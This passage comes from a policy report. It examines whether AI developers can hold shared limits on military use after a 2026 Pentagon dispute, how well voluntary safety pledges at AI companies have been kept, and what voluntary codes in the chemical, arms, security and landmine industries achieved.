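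These percentages make the reaction look larger than it was. Lee did not say how many people removed the app. By Sunday, ChatGPT's daily US users were only 2% below the previous week's level, and on Monday its worldwide use rose 3%. ChatGPT's mobile audience was about 60 times as large as Claude's. Claude had also climbed roughly 100 places in the app rankings in the weeks before February 22, so the dispute's final week cannot explain most of its rise. The long-term effect on Anthropic's business was unclear, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026).

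Still, OpenAI had agreed with the Pentagon on stronger surveillance wording by March 2, after three days of criticism. Customers can therefore influence a contract while its terms can still change. To sustain a common limit, they would have to keep penalizing companies that cross it even after news coverage fades, and they cannot react to undisclosed terms.

The boycott targeted OpenAI, although xAI had accepted the Pentagon's wording first. OpenAI was better known and had just said that it shared Anthropic's limits. A public commitment can therefore help hold a limit by making it more embarrassing to cross. The risk of embarrassment also gives cautious executives a reason to make no commitment, and Google's leaders had made none during the February dispute.

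Staff can also deter a company from abandoning a shared limit, especially skilled researchers whom a rival would happily hire. Axios reported that the companies might fear revolts like the one that led Google to leave Project Maven in 2018. The 2026 letter began with a much smaller share of the workforce than its press coverage suggested. When Axios first counted the signatures, just over 160 came from Google, whose parent company employed nearly 200,000 people, and just over 40 from OpenAI, which had fewer than 10,000. Many more signed later, but employers care more about how many would have resigned, and few are known to have done so. Google signed its classified agreement in April despite another staff letter.

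Anthropic's valuation kept rising despite its refusal of the Pentagon. The Next Web put it at about $900 billion in May, up from $380 billion in February. The company was growing quickly for other reasons, so this does not show that the refusal was profitable. But its rivals now know that a developer can lose the Pentagon as a customer and still do very well.

### Identical terms and the law

OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to every developer. A binding promise to do so would reduce M, because the Pentagon could no longer give the first company to concede a better deal than the rest. Each company would also know what its rivals had been offered. But the Pentagon would have more reason to refuse the first company's request if it then had to grant the same terms to every other company. Michael also wanted identical terms for all companies, but he wanted those terms to allow "all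 lawful use".

Courts can change the penalty for holding out. If the buyer in the example could stop buying from a company but not punish it, a lone holdout would earn nothing instead of losing 100. A company would then prefer standing alone to joining its rivals if c was above 200, rather than 300. Judge Lin's ruling in California lets the Pentagon drop a supplier but not retaliate against it. The D.C. Circuit's ruling leaves the threat of retaliation in place for now.

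A statute would do more than either. If the law barred the Pentagon from buying the prohibited service from anyone, a company could not profit by breaking the common limit. A statute could also bind suppliers that would never join a voluntary limit, though foreign developers and freely downloadable models raise separate problems.

### What the example leaves out

In the example, each company either holds or accepts, and everyone can see which. Real contracts are much less clear. OpenAI says it kept its red lines, while its critics say it gave them up. Askell and colleagues recognised this weakness in their own analysis, writing that an unclear agreement may leave no "bright line" between keeping and breaking it. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), a review of the models of safety commitments, notes that these models also treat developers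 as entirely safe or entirely unsafe.

Even people with Pentagon experience could not tell whether OpenAI had kept to the limit. Brad Carson, co-founder of a political group that Anthropic partly funds, told The Intercept (2026) that he did not believe the contract really excluded intelligence agencies such as the NSA. Another former official called the word "intentional" a "get out of jail free card". If specialists disagree about whether a company has crossed a limit, its rivals can't respond reliably.

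A buyer can also weaken a limit without asking anyone to drop it. If the buyer asks for fewer refusals, as the Pentagon did, a company could keep its contract wording and gradually train its model to refuse less. The example does not account for that kind of change.

The example also assumes that the buyer concedes at a fixed rate, but real governments change. Developers that expect a more sympathetic administration might hold out longer, and an administration that expects this might move faster to replace them.

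Finally, the example combines moral objections and lost revenue in a single number. Askell and colleagues assumed that companies are driven only by profit to examine a kind of worst case, though they did not find the assumption plausible. They warned that it can be self-fulfilling, which could happen with a common limit. An executive who assumes that rivals care only about money will expect them to take the contract, and will be more likely to take it first.

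## What voluntary pledges have changed at AI companies

AI and robotics companies have been making public promises about safety and weapons since at least 2014, so executives who wonder whether their rivals would keep a common limit can consult that record. They need to distinguish whether a company does what it pledged (adherence) from whether it does so because of the pledge (effect).

Whether a company keeps a pledge doesn't show whether the pledge changed what it did. A company that keeps a promise to test its models might have tested them anyway. xAI promised in 2024 to publish a safety framework by February 2025, but had only a draft by then and published a revised version in August. Without the promise, it might never have written the framework at all.

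An outsider can tell whether a company kept a pledge only if the pledge is specific and the company's conduct is visible. To tell whether the pledge changed that conduct, the outsider also needs evidence of what the company would have done without it. That evidence could come from similar companies that made no pledge, from the company's conduct before it signed, or from someone who knows that the pledge changed a decision. Researchers have made such comparisons in older industries, but studies of AI companies mostly measure whether they kept their pledges.

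### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to President Biden's White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 indicators, each based on a passage from the original text. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed it had done what it promised, and 0 otherwise. Two researchers independently scored each of the 16 companies on every indicator. They agreed on about three quarters of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their co-authors.

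The average score was 52%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%. Average scores varied even more between commitments than between companies.

| Commitment | Average score | Notable result |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Companies that made no such models got the points anyway |
| Report publicly on models | 64% | All 16 reported what their models can do |
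| Research risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their safety teams |
| Share information about risks | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic scored for sharing with the government |
| Attack their own models to find weaknesses | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every risk listed |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% | Nobody scored for helping citizens understand AI |
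| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protect model weights from theft | 17% | 11 companies scored zero |

The paper's text lists Palantir among the 11 companies that scored zero on protecting weights, but its detailed scores show full marks for Palantir. The averages of 52% and 17% are consistent with a score of zero. Full marks would raise them to about 53% and 23%, which would not change the overall picture.

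Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, while those that signed in September averaged 44.6%. The two extra months are unlikely to explain the gap, because both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring ended. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the gap mostly reflects which companies were willing to sign first and is weak evidence that signing changed their behavior. Size may also matter. Six of the larger developers belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, and they averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Inflection, a small company that signed in July, scored 37%.

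### What the scores cannot show

A company could guard its weights well and still score zero if it published nothing about how it did so. It would have a decent reason for keeping quiet, since describing its defences might help a thief. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. The 17% therefore measures how much outsiders can check, and the weights may be safer than it suggests.

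Elsewhere the scoring was generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents some abuse from being detected. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step because the commitment was too vague to support a stricter test.

The scores are even weaker evidence that the commitments changed what companies did, because the study included no companies that had declined to sign and no scores from before the commitments. Part of the search asked what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, so a company could earn a point for something it did months before it signed, or up to a year and a half before in Apple's case. Every company reported its models' capabilities, but Wang and colleagues thought the market clearly rewarded that anyway.

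In Transformer's 2024 article *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman pointed out that OpenAI's rewards for reporting flaws did not cover flaws in its models. He thought the pledge was so vague that a programme with many such exclusions arguably complied. Wang and colleagues later gave OpenAI full marks on this commitment, so either the programme had improved by then or they were more lenient. Transformer also cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o into one week. According to a whistleblower, staff planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. A yes-or-no score for internal testing does not measure how thorough the testing was.

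### The Seoul promise to publish a framework

At a summit in Seoul on May 21, 2024, sixteen companies made a promise that was easier to check. Each would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in early 2025, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). A framework describes which dangerous abilities a company will look for in its models, such as helping to make biological weapons, and what it will do if it finds them. The companies also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set.

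Four more companies signed later. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The 12 were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six of the 20 signatories as having published no safety policy: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight signatories, including all three Chinese ones, as having broken their promise.

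The timing suggests that the promise had some effect. More than half of the 12 companies announced their frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), and the deadline fell in February of that year. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the promise mattered most for the others. All 12 companies were signatories, which also suggests an effect, although the companies willing to sign may simply have been the ones willing to write a framework.

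METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the 12 frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Cohere's had neither. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all 12 against 65 criteria, drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could have promised much more by copying what others already did.

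These scores measure what companies wrote down. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) observed that outsiders often can't tell whether a company follows its own framework. Anthropic and G42 had promised to commission outside reviews of their compliance, but Anthropic's reviewers check whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the safeguards work.

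### How companies rewrote their frameworks

Stelling and colleagues also compared successive versions of two frameworks from 2025. In February xAI promised that outside experts would test its safeguards, but in August it said only that it might show such experts unredacted versions of its publications. It also replaced a promise to notify law enforcement immediately in some cases with "may notify".

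Google DeepMind had set one of the thresholds in its voluntary pledge at AI that substantially speeds up AI research, giving a doubling of the pace as an example. In the new version, it removed that number, stopped naming the three internal councils that oversaw its decisions, and allowed itself to justify releasing a model by how little risk it added compared with competitors' models. But it also added the harmful manipulation of people to the dangers the pledge covers.

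Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these cuts. The companies may have had good reasons, but the pledge they made in Seoul allowed them to change their frameworks only if they publicly explained why. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, keeps a copy of the pledge, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

OpenAI announced its own revision in April 2025, which *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described as bringing "stronger requirements" for reducing risk. Critics noticed that the revision made tests for disinformation optional. Fortune (2025) also reported criticism of a clause that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

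Anthropic made the largest change. When it published the first framework of this kind in September 2023, it promised stricter safeguards as its models became more capable and implied that it would pause if it could not provide them. It dropped the implied promise on February 24, 2026, the day Hegseth gave it a deadline to remove its limits on military use. Anthropic did not mention the Pentagon in its published reasons. Anthropic (2026) explained that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that no company could meet the highest security standards alone. Semafor quoted an executive who saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

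Anthropic's old pledge was weaker than many people thought. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund, who write for the research organisation GovAI, recalled that since the policy's second version a footnote had let the company lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent safeguards. The pledge also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. Williams and Freund had doubted that the company would ever pause, but they still thought that dropping the pledge made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks.

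Anthropic kept its existing protections and promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also promised to try to match a competitor's better safeguards if it can do so at a similar cost.

The same announcement contains some of the best available evidence that a pledge had an effect. Anthropic credited its policy with pushing it to develop classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and it put the full set of safeguards in place in May 2025. The company has an interest in believing this, but it is also in a position to know why it built the classifiers, and it admitted that other parts of the policy had failed. It also took credit for the similar frameworks that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted soon after Anthropic's. The timing is consistent with that claim, though both companies might have adopted frameworks anyway.

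Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind now make some of their protections depend on what their competitors do. Stelling and colleagues warned that if one company lowers its standards, the baseline for the others falls too. These conditions rest on the mutual expectations that a safety norm needs, but they let one careless company release the others from their promises.

Seven outside reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, were harsher in July 2026. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause, and called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Axios noted that several of the reviewers are prominent advocates on the subject, but Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's own documents support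 much of the finding.

A serious incident can also prompt a company to act. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that in August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI changed several safety practices and began rewriting its framework. OpenAI had also concluded that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the framework's critical threshold for cyber capabilities, but the break-in probably accounted for much of the urgency.

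### Google's weapons pledge and Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. The project's software was meant to pick out objects such as vehicles in the footage, and Google supplied some of it. After journalists revealed the company's role in March 2018, about 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to cancel the work and promise never to build "warfare technology". About a dozen resigned. On June 1 the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ended in 2019.

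Six days later Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a set of AI principles. He pledged that Google would not build weapons or other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to ...". He also ruled out surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms". He added that Google would continue to work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

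Google had already decided to leave Maven when it made the pledge, so the pledge can't have caused that decision. Pressure from staff probably led to both the decision and the pledge. The pledge's wording might not have excluded Maven, since Google could argue that the principal purpose of software that labels objects is not to injure anyone.

The pledge seems to have influenced at least one later decision. In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, and that it lacked some of the required government certifications. The second reason makes it hard to know how much the principles mattered.

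Google took on more government and military work while the pledge was in force. In 2021, it and Amazon won a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. In December 2022, the Pentagon chose it as one of four companies to share a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. Neither contract clearly broke the pledge, because general cloud services are not weapons, but Google could not easily see how these customers used the services.

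On February 4, 2025, Google deleted the pledge on weapons and surveillance that had been in its AI principles for more than six and a half years. By then OpenAI had lifted its ban on military use, and Anthropic and Meta had made their models available to American defence agencies. Two senior Google executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, explained the new principles by citing global competition over AI and arguing that democracies should lead in the field. In the new text, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law but rules out no particular use. Five months later, Google received one of the Pentagon's four AI agreements.

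### OpenAI's ban on military use

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited both "weapons development" and "military and warfare" uses. That day the company removed the phrase "military and warfare" but kept a rule against using its services to harm people, with developing or using weapons as an example. OpenAI said the new policy was clearer and that it wanted to allow some national security work, such as a project with a Pentagon research agency to secure open-source software.

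OpenAI had no known contract of its own for military operations while the ban was in place, but Microsoft also sold access to OpenAI's models under its own terms. The Intercept later reported that in October 2023 Microsoft had suggested that the Pentagon use OpenAI's image generator to help train battle management systems. OpenAI said it had taken no part in this. A company can therefore keep its own pledge while a partner that sells its models offers them for the prohibited use.

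After the ban ended, OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, a weapons company, on defences against drones in December 2024, and won its Pentagon award in June 2025. In 2026, Shoker predicted that companies' military policies would change again because they respond to pressures the public can't see, including from their own employees.

Meta also banned military use of its Llama models, but anyone can download the weights, and the ban restrained rule-abiding users more than others. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had built a tool on Llama despite the ban. A few days later Meta made an exception for American national security agencies and their contractors.

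### The 2018 pledge on lethal autonomous weapons

In July 2018 the Future of Life Institute published a pledge to "neither participate in nor support" the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Signatories also asked governments to adopt strong laws against such weapons. More than 160 companies and organisations and about 2,400 individuals signed it. Google DeepMind signed as an organisation, and its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, signed as an individual, as did Elon Musk.

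The pledge has no end date, and signatories did not have to report what they did. Most of them had probably never planned to build such weapons, so their compliance is weak evidence that the pledge had any effect.

The pledge evidently did not stop the companies of its best-known signatories, Hassabis and Musk, from accepting terms that leave room for the weapons the two men had promised not to support. Hassabis helped to explain Google's decision to drop its own weapons pledge in 2025, and Google's 2026 agreement with the Pentagon reportedly has only the weaker "should not" wording on autonomous weapons. xAI, which Musk founded five years after signing, has accepted all lawful uses and bid for Pentagon work on autonomous drone software. Neither company's conduct proves a breach. Musk did not sign for xAI, and the drones might not choose human targets.

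### The robot makers' letter of 2022

Clearpath Robotics, a Canadian company, promised in 2014 not to build killer robots. In October 2022 it signed an open letter with Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Open Robotics and the Chinese company Unitree. The six promised not to add weapons to their general-purpose robots or help others do so. They also pledged to review customers' intended uses "when possible". They did not object to existing technologies that governments use to defend themselves.

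People had already attached guns to walking robots, and the companies worried that this would make customers afraid of their products. Keeping the promise was therefore good for business, at least while they had many more civilian customers than military ones. This may explain why the letter has lasted better than the AI developers' pledges.

The pledge not to arm robots did less to control buyers. In May 2024, Chinese state television showed soldiers training with a rifle mounted on a robot dog that looked like a Unitree model. Unitree said that it did not sell to the military. If that was true, the company had kept its promise, but someone else had armed one of its robots.

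Boston Dynamics went further and supported a bill in Massachusetts to restrict armed robots. The bill would have bound companies that never signed the letter, such as Ghost Robotics, which made a robot dog that another company fitted with a rifle in 2021. But the bill exempted the American military.

### What the pledges gave staff, reporters and lawmakers

The best argument for voluntary pledges is that other people can cite them against the company. In May 2024 about 200 Google DeepMind employees signed a letter against military contracts, arguing that such work conflicted with Google's own AI principles. They could accuse the company of breaking its word, which is harder for executives to dismiss than a political disagreement. Employees who wrote to Google about its classified agreement in April 2026 could no longer cite that pledge. But Google had rejected the 2024 letter's demands too,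 so the pledge had strengthened the employees' argument without giving them much power.

Written promises also help reporters notice when a company changes its policy. Two days after OpenAI removed its ban on military use, The Intercept revealed the change by comparing the old policy with the new one. Companies still face few consequences when a change is noticed, and neither OpenAI in 2024 nor Google in 2025 restored what it had deleted.

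Lawmakers have made the most use of companies' voluntary pledges. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. Stelling and colleagues report that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and New York's RAISE Act also require frameworks. Legislators could write these rules more easily because several companies had already shown that such frameworks were possible.

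A law that fines companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. Anthropic and OpenAI have both dealt with this by writing a separate document that covers their legal obligations. OpenAI (2026) published its document in May to show how its practices match the California and European rules, and kept its Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond them. Companies may therefore remain freest to change their most ambitious promises.

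The laws that grew out of pledges are also about development norms. California's law and the European code concern how companies assess and control dangerous models, and the European Union's AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes. No pledge on military use has become a law that binds the Pentagon, so Google and OpenAI could withdraw theirs without anyone's permission.

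## What voluntary codes have changed in other industries

The chemical industry offers better evidence than AI does on whether a voluntary code changes what companies do. Since 1987, American plants that handle large amounts of toxic chemicals have had to report their emissions to the government, whether or not their owners signed the industry's code. Economists can therefore compare emissions from signatories and non-signatories. Much less data exists on the codes closest to weapons, which cover arms makers, private security companies and makers of landmine parts.

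### Responsible Care and pollution

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The industry's main American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a code of more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt. Jennifer Nash, who studied such codes, noted that trade associations impose them only in industries that the public thinks unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control.

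The code prescribed activities rather than results. Members had to keep reducing waste, but each set its own targets and could arguably comply by using less office paper. Companies also graded their own progress. The association could expel a member but had never done so, and one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". This leniency was partly due to antitrust law.

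*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) followed 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996. It weighted each chemical by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

Companies that joined were dirtier than similar companies, and they cleaned up no faster afterwards. In some estimates they improved more slowly, but the difference lost statistical significance once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so anyone studying only members could have credited the code with the decline. After 1990 the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by only about 2 among members. King and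 Lenox suggested that the code might have helped more among non-members, by drawing attention to them.

Companies chose whether to join, which complicates the comparison. Those that found pollution hardest to cut may have joined to get help, which would make the code look less effective than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, addressed this by using facts about a company's other plants. For example, political pressure on Dow Chemical in New Jersey might lead the whole company to join without directly changing what its Louisiana plant emits. They also criticised some of the earlier study's data, in which a plant whose output had fallen by 20% might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

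In an early draft, they found no reduction in pollution from membership, and some estimates showed a 7–9% increase in pollution per employee. In the final version, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Since the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, this would cancel about four years of reductions. The figure depends heavily on the method, but neither pair of researchers found that the code reduced pollution.

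### Accidents and outside audits

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found a better result in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* for accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. They estimated that membership prevented about three such accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%.

The evidence for that figure is weak. It is statistically significant only by a loose standard, and the study found no significant effect on fatal accidents. Members' plants had more accidents than other plants, at 1.59 a year per 100 plants compared with 1.12. The benefit therefore depends on the estimate that they would have had 4.31 without the code. The same method gives 6.70 for the accidents most relevant to the code, which is impossible because those accidents are a subset of the total. Matching members' plants with similar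 ones outside the programme gave a smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The code probably prevented some accidents, but far fewer than the headline figure implies.

There are good reasons why the code might have worked for accidents and failed for pollution. Chief executives had to sign annual safety reports, and executives from leading companies pressured laggards at regional meetings. Safer plants also save their owners money on insurance and legal claims, while cutting pollution often requires expensive new equipment and may bring no profit.

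The chemical industry responded to its critics with outside checks. In *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (Duke Chronicle, 2002), Terry Yosie of the American Chemistry Council said a "modernized management system" had replaced the old codes. According to a federal report cited by Andrew King in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), his research with Lenox played a direct role in improving the programme. Outside certification became compulsory in 2005. Under the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Management System*, members must still pass audits by approved independent firms. Canada's chemical association agreed to adopt the same model in February 2026, according to *ACC, Canada's CIAC Align Responsible Care Certifications* (Chemical Processing, 2026).

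The audits seem to have changed little. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants inside and outside the programme between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities.

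A likely reason is that the auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and pursuing goals, but did not require any particular level of emissions. The code also had less to add over time, because laws and regulations covered 13% of its original activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002, according to a draft of the emissions study (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013).

### The 33/50 programme and the threat of regulation

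In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched the 33/50 programme, which asked companies to volunteer to help cut national emissions of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. About 1,300 companies joined. They received certificates and good publicity, and faced no penalty if they dropped out. Emissions had halved by 1994, a year early.

Much of the reduction in toxic releases reported under the EPA's voluntary 33/50 programme had other causes. GAO calculated in *Toxic Substances* (1994) that about 40% of the reductions reported up to 1992 came before the programme started, and that companies outside it made about 26%. *Impact of EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases* (Bi and Khanna, 2008) pointed to legal requirements as another cause. An international treaty was already phasing out two of the programme's 17 chemicals because they damage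 the ozone layer, and emissions of those two fell by 86%, compared with 40% for the rest. Companies also expected stricter limits under the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act.

Economists still disagree about whether the programme itself reduced emissions. In *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, Vidovic and Khanna (2011) studied 2,034 facilities whose parent companies had joined. They found that facilities that made their own commitments cut emissions no more than those that did not. However, *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program* (2012) found that participating facilities cut emissions significantly faster than others.

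Part of the dispute is over which facilities participated. The EPA counted a whole company as a participant even if only one of its facilities joined, and Bi and Khanna found that just 1,033 of the 5,832 facilities owned by participating companies had joined. Studies that count all 5,832 could miss a real effect at those that did. The programme may have sped up cuts at those facilities, but it cannot be credited with most of the national reduction.

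The metal-finishing industry, which plates and coats metal parts, allows a more direct comparison between a voluntary programme and a threat of law. The EPA proposed new limits on the industry's wastewater in 1995 and stricter ones in 2001. Meanwhile the agency and the industry ran a voluntary programme with seven numerical goals. Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton (2009), in *Evaluating the role of EPA policy levers*, studied 199 facilities, 65 of which had joined. Over the whole period, membership brought little or no extra reduction in air emissions, although members did better than non-members in the later years. The threat of regulation was associated with significant cuts by both groups, even though the EPA exempted the industry from the final rule in 2003.

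The threat of government action can also give an industry's own inspectors more power. American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. King and Lenox contrasted the institute with Responsible Care because the institute could call on a government regulator. By 2000 it had twice shown the regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. The political scientist Joseph Rees judged the institute highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. His evidence is a detailed history that doesn't compare members with non-members, as studies of the chemical industry can.

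### Arms makers and procurement fraud

In 1985 federal investigators were examining 45 of the Pentagon's 100 largest contractors for suspected offences such as overcharging. A presidential commission urged the industry to police itself, and 32 companies signed the Defense Industry Initiative on Business Ethics and Conduct in 1986. They promised to write and teach a code of ethics, protect employees who reported wrongdoing, and disclose violations to the government. They also agreed to answer a yearly questionnaire and have outside accountants review their answers. The accountants could confirm that a company had a complaints hotline, but not that it had stopped overcharging. The initiative could not fine anyone, though the government could prosecute a contractor or bar it from new work.

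There seems to be no study comparing fraud by signatories with fraud by other contractors. Individual scandals are poor evidence either way. An FBI investigation that became public in 1988 led to more than 60 convictions for bribery and related crimes in defence procurement, but some of the crimes predated the initiative. Boeing, a member, paid $615 million in 2006 to settle claims that partly concerned its hiring of an Air Force official who had overseen its contracts. Membership did not rule out serious misconduct, but there might have been more without the initiative.

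The initiative's main practices became law. Since December 2008, federal rules have required most large contractors to have a code of ethics and to disclose credible evidence of certain crimes. A company that knowingly fails to disclose can lose its right to bid. The Justice Department had pressed for the change because contractors rarely made voluntary disclosures. As with California's law on AI safety frameworks, officials modeled the rules on companies' promises and acted because those promises had fallen short.

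### Private security companies

In September 2007 guards from Blackwater, a company protecting American diplomats, killed 17 Iraqi civilians in Nisour Square in Baghdad. Three years later 58 security companies signed an International Code of Conduct, which limits when guards may use force and requires companies to vet them and report incidents. More than 700 companies had signed by 2013.

That year companies, governments and civil society groups founded an association to oversee the code. It certifies and monitors members, hears complaints, and can suspend or expel a company. Only about 135 companies joined initially. Signing the code had required almost nothing of companies, while membership brought fees and scrutiny, so the drop from signatories to members suggests that many signatories had wanted the reputational benefit of signing without the oversight.

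Some buyers insist on compliance. The State Department requires membership for its main contract for protecting diplomats, and the Pentagon requires its security contractors to meet a related management standard. Swiss law also requires companies that provide security abroad from Switzerland to follow the code. A company that loses its standing can therefore lose customers. Supporters of setting norms through a common military buyer hope that buyer will put the same pressure on AI developers.

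No one knows whether members harm fewer civilians. War zones have no equivalent of the public register of toxic emissions, and much of the information about shootings comes from the companies and their clients. Criminal law has also been an unreliable safeguard. An American jury convicted four of the Blackwater guards in 2014, and President Trump pardoned them in 2020.

### Makers of landmine parts

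In the mid-1990s Human Rights Watch identified 47 American companies that had helped to make antipersonnel mines or their components, and asked them to stop. Seventeen had agreed by 1997, including the electronics company Motorola. Alliant Techsystems, a leading mine producer, refused. Most of the companies that agreed had little to lose, because mine parts brought an electronics company little money and a risk of terrible publicity.

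No auditor checked these promises, and a company that broke one risked only embarrassment. The promises could also change little, because the United States had banned exports of antipersonnel mines in 1992 and was buying few new ones.

In December 1997, 122 states signed a treaty banning antipersonnel mines. Campaigners and governments such as Canada's did far more than the component makers to bring it about. The number of countries producing the mines has since fallen from more than 50 to about a dozen, although some would probably have stopped anyway. The United States never joined. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left because of the threat from Russia, which shows that even a binding ban can lose support when governments think they need the weapon.

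### Audits, penalties, buyers and law

King concluded that effective codes rely on pressure from campaigners or a threat of regulation, and often on outside checks of compliance. He also thought they need a forum for revising the rules. The table also includes buyers' demands, which matter more for military suppliers than for most chemical companies.

| Code | Outside audit | Penalty for a breach | Buyer demands it | Threat of law | Evidence of effect |
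|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before 2005 | No | Expulsion, never used by 2000 | No general requirement | Some after Bhopal | No fall in pollution; probably fewer accidents |
| Responsible Care since 2005 | Yes, of management systems | Loss of certification or membership | No general requirement | Law already covered most of it | No detectable gain from audits |
| 33/50 | No, but public emissions data | None | No | Strong for some chemicals | Disputed |
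| Metal finishing | No, but members reported progress | None | No | Strong | Little from the programme; cuts by everyone under the threat |
| Nuclear operators | Yes, by the industry's institute | Referral to the regulator | No | Strong | Judged successful, with no comparison group |
| Arms makers | Partly | None from the initiative; government could bar a contractor | Yes, by regulation since 2008 | Strong | Not measured |
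| Private security | Yes | Suspension or expulsion | Yes, some governments | Varies by country | Not measured |
| Landmine parts | No | Bad publicity | No | Strong | 17 of 47 companies renounced the work |

The threat of law is the best-supported way to make voluntary codes work, though the only direct test comes from one small industry. Audits that examine procedures look disappointing. Pressure from buyers is promising in private security, but nobody has measured its results.

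### What military AI has

AI development norms now have all four features to some degree. The September 2026 commitments provide for outside audits, and national security agencies must test the AI they use. California's fines and federal export controls provide penalties and make the threat of further law credible.

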